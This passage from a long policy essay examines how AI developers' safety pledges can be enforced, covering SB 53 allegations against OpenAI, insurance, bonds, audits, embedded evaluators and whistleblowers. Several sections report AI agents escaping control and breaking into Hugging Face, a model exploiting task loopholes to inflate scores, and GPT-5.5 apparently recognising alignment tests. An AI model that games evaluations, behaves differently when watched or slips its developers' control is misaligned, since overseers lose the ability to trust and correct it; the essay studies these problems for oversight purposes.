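### The allegations against OpenAI

The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of failing to meet even that standard. Its first complaint, in February 2026, was about safeguards OpenAI considered unnecessary for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. California's Department of Justice would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

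The second set of allegations, in September, is easier for an outsider to check. In May, OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document that SB 53 requires. It has risk tiers for cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI committed to assigning each new model a tier from one to three in every category, with protections to match, but then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

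OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It told Forlini that its older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that the new document explained how its practices fitted specific regulations. It had published evaluations of these models under the older framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project replies that the older framework includes no assessment of loss of control, the danger the Hugging Face break-in had just made prominent.

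OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, or may read its commitment differently. But it didn't explain in its public answer why the tiers are missing, and the allegation about them is the stronger of the two. If a court counted each of the three releases as one violation and imposed the maximum penalty for each, OpenAI would owe $3 million, or about 79 minutes of revenue.

California has since acted against OpenAI, mainly over the break-in. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September, then served a subpoena that also covered other cybersecurity incidents (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own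 internal policies and kept testing despite having evidence that its security was too weak.

He is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, so neither claim directly seeks a fine under SB 53. He wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI earns $2,500 in about four seconds, but the total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under the Unfair Competition Law and a related law, counting misleading communications with doctors and patients as separate violations.

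Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. Surrendering the profits would reduce g directly, and unlike a fixed fine, the amount would grow with the company's gain. A court order to change its practices could also delay OpenAI's research, which might worry the company more than a fine.

OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to OpenAI's published technical reports and the safeguards it has strengthened, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

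The case also shows how little outsiders may know about the chance that a breach will be detected. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of its agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. The incidents were not necessarily all attacks or broken promises, but by these figures the public count left out about two-thirds of them.

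### Compulsory insurance

Regulators could require developers that can't pay for an accident to buy liability insurance before they train or release a dangerous model. The insurer would then have its own money at stake, and it could inspect the developer, charge more for poor security, or refuse cover. If a developer can't operate without cover, a refusal has much the same effect as denying it a licence.

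But insurance can weaken deterrence. Suppose Larkfield's insurer would pay a penalty of 800 and recover only 100 of it through higher premiums. Larkfield would expect to lose 0.5 × (200 + 100), or 150, from a breach that gains it 500. Insurers usually deal with this by refusing to pay for deliberate wrongdoing, which leaves the victims with a claim against a company that may not have the money. Insurance therefore suits accidents caused by carelessness better than broken pledges.

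Insurance may also be unavailable for the worst cases. In November 2026, four campaign groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites a warning in Anthropic's amended stock-market prospectus that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. Companies tend to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so this isn't a forecast, but insurers do have limited capital. If they couldn't cover such an incident, a legal requirement to insure against everything would amount to a ban. A requirement to insure up to a limit would leave the developer with little to lose from any harm above it.

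### Posted bonds

A developer that posts its own money as a bond can't pass the loss to an insurer. It can forfeit the bond simply for continuing to train after the danger sign appeared, so no one has to wait for harm or prove how much the breach caused.

Someone still has to decide whether the danger sign appeared, and each obvious judge has a bias. Larkfield wants its money back, a regulator may want to look tough, and an arbitrator who depends on developers for work may want to please them. The parties can reduce the problem by specifying the test in advance, appointing the judge before any dispute arises, and sending forfeited money to a compensation fund that neither side controls. They can't remove it entirely, because test results can be ambiguous, as Anthropic found with its own thresholds. An outside auditor could at least supply evidence that doesn't come from the developer.

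Bonds are also harder on small companies. A bond of 800 costs Larkfield 24 a year if it can raise money at 3%. The same bond would cost a start-up 120 a year at 15%, and many start-ups couldn't raise the money at all. Large developers might then welcome a bond as protection from competition.

This is a good reason not to demand bonds from every company that uses AI, but a weaker one for exempting small companies that train the most dangerous models. A company that can afford to train a leading model can probably afford a bond too. The harder case is a company that makes a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by altering one whose weights are public. Its small size wouldn't make the model safer, and Shavell's argument applies to it most strongly because it has the least to lose.

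### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes a way to make developers pay for a catastrophe before it happens. No court could collect damages after a large enough disaster, but the carelessness that could cause one will sometimes cause a smaller accident first. Weil would have courts add punitive damages to the ordinary compensation in those smaller cases, to reflect the much worse harm the developer had risked.

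Suppose training a certain kind of model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm worth 1,000,000, which is more than the developer could pay. The expected harm is 100 per model. If one such model in ten causes a small accident that reveals the danger, punitive damages of 1,000 per accident would make developers expect to pay 100 per model, equal to the expected harm. Weil would combine this with compulsory insurance so that the damages could be paid.

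The Hugging Face break-in is close to the kind of case he has in mind. Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets, so the compensation might be modest. Yet OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Ordinary damages would cover what happened to the datasets, but not the risk of something worse that the attack revealed.

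The main difficulty is that a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If it put the risk at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the damages would be ten times as high, and experts' estimates differ by more than that. American constitutional law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the ordinary compensation. An accident would therefore seldom support an award of 100 times the damage it did.

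Developers would also have a strong reason to keep quiet about near misses, which are often visible only to the company that had them. A court could reduce the damages for a developer that reported an incident promptly and increase them for one that hid it. The reduction would have to be large, because a developer that expects nobody else to find out is comparing the reduced penalty with no penalty.

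## Commissioning a third-party audit

Fines and bonds deter only breaches that somebody discovers, and the promisor often knows far more than anyone who might discover one. A third-party audit narrows that gap by letting an outside body check the promisor's claims against non-public information. It can make detection more likely and may turn up evidence of what the promisor intends. How much it achieves depends on terms that the parties usually settle before the audit begins.

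### What an audit can establish

An auditor can examine whether a danger sign has appeared, what resources the promisor has, and what decisions and preparations it has already made, but not a choice the promisor hasn't yet faced. If Larkfield's leaders must decide next year whether to halt a training run, no document records what they will do.

The evidence an auditor can reach is still useful, because it is the kind Ayres and Klass would have a court look for. Suppose an auditor finds that Larkfield has enough cash to survive a six-month halt, has warned customers in their contracts of a possible halt, and has authorized named staff to order one. If 60% of sincere developers and 15% of insincere ones would have done all this, the likelihood ratio is 4, and the regulator's confidence in Larkfield's sincerity rises from 80% to 94%. The auditor might instead find that Larkfield has contracted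 to deliver a new model by a date it couldn't meet if it halted. If the danger sign appeared, Larkfield couldn't keep both that contract and its promise to halt.

Some insincere developers will make the preparations because they know an auditor is coming. This makes the preparations weaker evidence of a developer's intentions, but they still leave the developer better able to halt.

### Choosing the claim

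A commission should name a claim that the auditor could find false. "Larkfield takes safety seriously" is not such a claim. The table lists claims that are closer to what a regulator needs.

| Larkfield's claim | What an auditor could check | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| We are ready to halt a run | The procedure, who has authority, and whether the company could afford it | Whether its leaders would order a halt |
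| The danger sign has not appeared | All the test results, including unreported ones, and a fresh run of the tests | Whether a better test would have found it |
| We have no other large training runs | Computing records, electricity use and payments to data centres | Runs on computers missing from those records |
| Our model weights are secure | Whether hired specialists can break in | Whether a better-funded thief could |

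OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) similarly recommends that evaluators of AI models state which claim a test was designed to support and how they checked that the result was valid. In one of its examples, METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, the model at first seemed able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours when reviewers threw out the successes the model had achieved by exploiting loopholes in the tasks.

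The claim being audited can also be an argument. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its argument about the dangers of AI that automates AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are poor at estimating how much AI speeds up their own work. An auditor that could only confirm whether the survey had taken place would have missed these weaknesses.

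*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors examine the whole company as well as its models. A model that passes every test can still be dangerous if thieves can copy it, or if the staff who find a problem have no way to stop the release. The paper also recommends that auditors choose their own criteria, since a company that chooses them can pick ones it already meets.

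### Who selects and pays the auditor

A company that hires its own auditor gives the auditor a reason to please it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) measures how much this matters, using a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and directly paid its auditor, so an auditor with a reputation for unfavourable reports could expect to lose business.

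The trial covered 473 plants, about half of which kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot). The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which honest readings would not have done. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a standard. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

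Under the usual system, a clean report was weak evidence that a plant met the particulate limit. Of every 100 plants, 41 actually met it, but auditors passed 93. Even if the 7 that failed were all over the limit, a plant that passed had only a 44% chance of having met it, compared with 41% for a plant chosen at random.

The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Pollution is also easier to measure than the safety of an AI model, because a second engineer can put the same kind of probe in the same chimney. But Larkfield's regulator could copy most of the design. It could keep a list of qualified auditors, assign one at random, pay it from a levy on all large developers, and have another team redo part of the work. The main obstacle is that very few organisations could do the audit, so the regulator might have only two to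 choose from.

An auditor that takes no payment from AI companies can still depend on them. METR is funded by donations. According to its *Featured Research*, it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but companies give it access to their models and free use of them, so it still needs their cooperation. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR admits that its need for good relations with companies shaped the work. It allowed companies to withdraw from the exercise without public disclosure, set a high bar for disputing redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that wasn't very relevant and that it couldn't firmly defend. METR stands by its conclusions, and few auditors are so frank. Allowing undisclosed withdrawals is the most worrying concession, because if companies with bad results withdraw, outsiders see only the results of those that stayed.

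Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that audits use standard terms so companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want a body, modelled on the American board that oversees the accountants of listed companies, to audit the auditors and have the power to withdraw their accreditation.

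### Conduct that changes under examination

An honest auditor can still measure the wrong thing if the subject knows when it is being tested. For example, American regulators tested the emissions of Volkswagen's diesel cars in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from clues such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running, and then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

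Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions by putting portable instruments in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Their results, published in 2014, showed that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and another 5 to 20 times. The company blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models. The laboratory tests were accurate for laboratory conditions but provided no evidence of how much the cars emitted on the road.

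AI models can also recognise tests, even if nobody at the company intended them to. OpenAI's playbook describes an evaluation of GPT-5.5 by Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies deception by AI models. Apollo told the model that a high score might lead its developer to block its release or make it unlearn what it knew, then watched for deliberate underperformance. The model still answered correctly. But its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of those trials, and in none of the comparison trials. Its good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of how it would act if it thought the consequences were real.

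One success in a behavioural test is enough to show that a model can write working malware, but no number of good results can show that it has no hidden aim, because a model that had one and recognised the tests might produce the same results. Regulators and the public increasingly want assurances of this harder kind, that a model won't resist its developers or help to train a successor that would. OpenAI acknowledges in its playbook that it does not try to settle how outsiders should evaluate such claims.

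An auditor can do what the West Virginia researchers did and examine ordinary use as well as tests. It can read records of what a model did inside the company, study what the model's training rewarded, and look for signs of deception in its internal workings. None of these methods can prove that a model has no hidden aim, but a model or its developer would find it harder to fake the results of all of them than of one. All of them require access that outsiders don't normally have.

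### Access and assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit can support. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take the company's word for.

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a starting point for all frontier AI.
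- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 takes still less for granted, and is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- AAL-4, also not yet feasible, would let the auditor rule out any significant deception by the company.

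A relying party that suspects insincerity needs an audit that can detect deception, and AAL-1 may not be enough. An auditor working at that level might confirm that Larkfield's declared training runs had stayed below the danger sign, while relying on Larkfield for the list of runs. That check is useful for finding an honest company's mistakes, but a company hiding a run would leave it off the list and pass.

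Stronger audits need access to a company's staff, the minutes of its decisions, and information about how it trained its models and divides its computing power. Companies reasonably fear leaks, so Brundage and colleagues would show the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under strict nondisclosure agreements. AI tools might also summarise material that auditors could not see directly, though the auditors would then have to trust the tools.

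### Interviews and time

An auditor can use documents to answer the questions it thinks to ask, but staff can point out questions it missed. An engineer might know that Larkfield's managers rewrote a test after a bad result, or that nobody has ever practised the halt. She is more likely to mention this if her manager isn't in the room and won't find out. METR proposed in October 2026 that developers allow private interviews with staff.

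The length of an audit limits what the auditor can check for itself. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR staff and another researcher investigated at OpenAI for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which the investigators said had significantly worse judgment than human researchers. Six days was enough to establish a great deal about one incident, but METR's later study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

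A long audit can be out of date by the time it is published. Brundage and colleagues note that a conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their systems. They propose attaching conditions to each finding and treating it as expired when those conditions no longer hold. For example, an auditor's finding that Larkfield's danger sign had not appeared might expire once the company had used 20% more computing power on the run.

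### Publication and redactions

Companies and auditors have argued hardest over what the auditors may publish. CNA carried a Reuters report in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication because they feared for their trade secrets, though Anthropic had become more open as its talks went on. The difficulty is partly genuine, because details of how a company trains its models may be both its most valuable secrets and the best evidence of how dangerous those models are.

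METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would have given others a roadmap and made the risks worse.

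That may well have been the right decision, but it meant that readers could not follow the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion and had to rely on METR's judgment. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A relying party should insist on at least that much, because a heavily redacted report can otherwise look complete.

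The same access let METR check Anthropic's public claims against its private ones. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its public August report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and added that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public sentence was defensible, but it left out most of the doubt. Anthropic decides for itself whether it has reached its thresholds, and outsiders could not have learned how close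 this decision was without an auditor who had read both versions.

### What follows a bad finding

An audit protects people only if someone acts on the result, so the terms of the commission should state in advance what happens when the result is bad. If the auditor finds that Larkfield can't halt a run, the company might have 30 days to fix the problem before it may train further. If the auditor finds that the danger sign has appeared, it might have to tell the regulator the same day, and Larkfield's bond might go to the compensation fund.

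The finding also has to reach someone who can act on it before the harm becomes permanent. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, including that companies should have time to fix findings before publication. This delay is sensible for a security hole that thieves could exploit as soon as they read about it, but less sensible for a broken promise, where it would mainly help the company. The terms of the audit can address both cases by letting the auditor alert the regulator at once and publish later.

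Companies also need protection against auditors' mistakes. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors before publication, but not influence the conclusions. They would send the full report to the board, the executives and, in some cases, a regulator.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Altman said the evaluators would have "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

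Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they hid. Anthropic compares the scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators keep resident examiners inside the largest banks. This comparison is slightly too favorable to Anthropic, because banks don't choose their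 examiners.

METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

METR published its own proposals the day before Anthropic's announcement. They included private interviews, timely publication and openness about limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, METR wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying the same questions would have.

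On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses their internal workings. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those Apollo and Transluce have agreed with OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
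|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors, with three exclusions | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Staff | May talk to METR as they would to a colleague, outside the excluded subjects | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with others | Pre-approved researchers, according to Mother Jones |
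| Publication | No veto; redactions in narrow, predefined categories | Redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions and results on internal-only models stay private |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. This rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it could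 also exclude an engineer's account of an unwritten decision, and that account may be the only direct evidence of insincerity.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually clear about the pilot's limits. The pilot runs for six weeks from early December. Transluce takes no payment, OpenAI approves its staff, and Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. It describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. It also can't publish results about internal-only models. This is a serious limit for anybody relying on a promise to halt, because the models that would test such a promise are still inside the company. The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which may act on them, but the announcement doesn't mention anything OpenAI would have to do in response to a bad finding.

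METR's work at OpenAI comes closer to that question. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Goodfire's work is closer to consultancy than to an audit because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish.

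Critics say all this falls well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that an independent investigation would not let the company decide so much of what the investigators see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and their research questions but concludes that OpenAI has not met the pledge. He also notes that OpenAI linked the programme to a later commitment, the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge.

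OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. Its head of frontier assurance, Lama Ahmad, says the access is deep and covers some of the most sensitive tools its researchers use. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

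On the terms published so far, the critics are right about the gap, since one of the assessors agrees with them. It is less clear what the gap implies about Altman's intentions. A sincere company might start with a narrow pilot because its lawyers and security staff object to anything wider. If 50% of sincere developers and 70% of insincere ones would fall short in this way at first, the shortfall would lower a regulator's confidence in the company's sincerity only from 80% to 74%. A second phase that was just as narrow would be stronger evidence of insincerity, because the company could no longer blame inexperience.

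### Insiders and whistleblowers

Staff may notice a broken promise long before an auditor does. Suppose 20 people at Larkfield would have to know about a secret training run, and each had a 10% chance of reporting it. If they decided independently, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, which few auditors could match. If fear of dismissal cut each person's chance to 2%, the chance of at least one report would fall to 33%. These figures are rough, because colleagues influence one another.

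AI companies have sometimes discouraged such reports. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it if they wanted to keep equity they had already earned. After the press exposed the practice, OpenAI dropped it, apologised, and said it had never taken away anyone's equity, according to NBC Bay Area's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements*. The following month, more than a dozen current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked companies to provide anonymous ways to report risks and to promise not to retaliate against people who raised them publicly. One signatory, Jacob Hilton, pointed out that an employee who discovered a broken commitment could tell only the company that broke it, according to InformationWeek's *OpenAI Employees Pen Letter Calling for Whistleblower Protections*.

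The question arose again in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All had publicly voiced alarm about AI, and they had helped with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in and the push for a shared standard on monitoring AI models. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes the *Wall Street Journal* as reporting that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

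The researchers deny breaking the rules and believe the reasons given were a pretext for punishing their advocacy. A report in Arabic, Elbadil's *باحثو OpenAI المفصولون ينكرون المخالفات ويحذرون من تقييد النقاش*, gives their individual accounts. Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident and reported the mistake immediately. She says she had received the access for recruitment work and had repeatedly asked the company to remove it. Korbak believes he followed professional norms in working with outside evaluators. The researchers say Balesni acted in good faith and removed all sensitive details before sharing anything outside.

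In a statement quoted by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI answered that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It did not explain what the further breach was.

Nobody outside the company can tell which account is correct. OpenAI may have had good grounds that it can't discuss, since a company with dangerous secrets has to enforce its rules about them. But even if the dismissals were justified, they could make an audit less informative. The remaining staff know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that reportedly concerned contact with outside evaluators, and they may say less to future evaluators. OpenAI could reassure them by publishing exactly what employees may tell evaluators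 and letting someone independent judge any alleged violation.

California's SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks who report a substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the law, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The law does not list private evaluators among the recipients, so an employee who takes the same concern to an embedded auditor may have to rely on the auditor's contract for protection. A regulator commissioning an audit of Larkfield should therefore write protection for staff into the contract.

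### What companies have to do

No general American law requires a leading AI developer to undergo an audit of this kind. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but it leaves them free to use few. An earlier draft would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed that clause. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further and asks for independent outside evaluation of the most capable models, with some exceptions.

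The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Anthropic says it pledged under the accord to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, in a passage quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company could satisfy either description with much less than employee-like access, so OpenAI may well be right that its November programme supports the accord, even though the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

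A rule that only requires a company to have an auditor would let the company set most of the terms that made the old system in Gujarat fail. The company could choose the auditor, pay it, limit what it sees and replace it after a bad report. Legislators would do better to specify who assigns the auditor and who checks its work, even if that meant fewer audits.

### What a year of clean inspections is worth

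An auditor can rarely look everywhere, so the relying party has to know how much to conclude when the auditor finds nothing. Suppose Larkfield is insincere and has secretly equipped one of its 50 computing sites to continue a training run after a public halt. Each quarter, inspectors visit 10 sites chosen at random, and they recognise the preparations if they visit that site.

The inspectors have a 40 in 50, or 80%, chance of missing that site in any one quarter. If they draw a fresh sample each time, the chance that they miss it all year is

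0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

If Larkfield is sincere, an audit has nothing to find and every year is clean. A clean year therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.41, or about 2.4. It raises the regulator's odds from 4:1 to almost 10:1, which takes its confidence in Larkfield's sincerity from 80% to about 91%. Reaching 99% this way would take 15 clean quarters, or nearly four years.

The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

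| Assumption | Chance that an insincere Larkfield has a clean year | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after a clean year |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 41% | 2.4 | 91% |
| Inspectors visit 25 sites a quarter | 6% | 16 | 98% |
| Inspectors recognise the preparations only half the time | 66% | 1.5 | 86% |
| Only half of insincere developers have begun preparing | 70% | 1.4 | 85% |
| Larkfield chooses which sites they visit | 100% | 1 | 80% |
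| No insincere developer has begun preparing | 100% | 1 | 80% |

Each quarter, the inspectors draw from all 50 sites, including those they have already visited, so Larkfield can never rule out an inspection at any of them. If the inspectors never repeated a visit, they would cover 40 of the 50 sites in a year, and a clean year would raise the regulator's confidence to 95%. But Larkfield could then move its equipment to a site they had already visited, knowing they would not return until January.

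Inspectors also wrongly report preparations at some sincere developers. If they did so at 5% of sincere developers each year, and correctly reported preparations at 59% of insincere ones, such a report would lower the regulator's confidence that a developer is sincere from 80% to about 25%. That would justify demanding an explanation and a second inspection, but perhaps not forfeiting a bond of 800.

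The last row of the table is the most important for a promise like Larkfield's. Inspectors can find preparations only if a developer has made some, and an insincere developer may not have thought about breaking its pledge yet. It may also not need to prepare. Larkfield could break a promise to halt by leaving the run going on the machines it already has.

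## Checking treaty commitments between states

A state that wants a banned weapon usually has to prepare for years. It needs plants, materials and trained staff, all of which arms-control inspectors can look for. But a few leaders may decide in private to break the treaty, or may not have decided yet, so inspectors can't look for the decision itself. They therefore focus on what a state could do, and how soon, rather than on what it wants.

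The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material peacefully. Under its standard agreement, it tries to detect the diversion of material to weapons "or for purposes unknown". An inspector who finds uranium missing doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to build a bomb, because the state has to explain where the uranium went. These inspections also protect the other parties if a new government has different intentions, because it inherits plants and stocks that inspectors have already counted.

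### Significant quantities and timeliness goals

The IAEA plans its inspections around two numbers. A significant quantity is roughly the smallest amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. A timeliness goal is the longest the agency wants such an amount to be missing before it notices.

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges.

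| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make bomb components from it | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
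| Low-enriched uranium (below 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Detection is timely only if it leaves enough time to respond, and these goals leave little or none. A state that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish the bomb components about three weeks before the next one. Even with spent fuel, inspectors could take the full three months to discover the loss. The goals are therefore a standard for inspectors' work, and meeting them doesn't guarantee that anyone could stop the state from building a bomb.

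The quantities are open to criticism too. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium, less than one significant quantity. Plutonium is also hard to measure precisely at large plants. At a plant that separated 8,000 kg a year, a 1% measurement error would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

Inspectors could visit more often, and at sensitive plants they are present almost continuously. Negotiators can also make a breach take longer, which gives inspectors more time to detect it.

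### Breakout time in the Iran agreement

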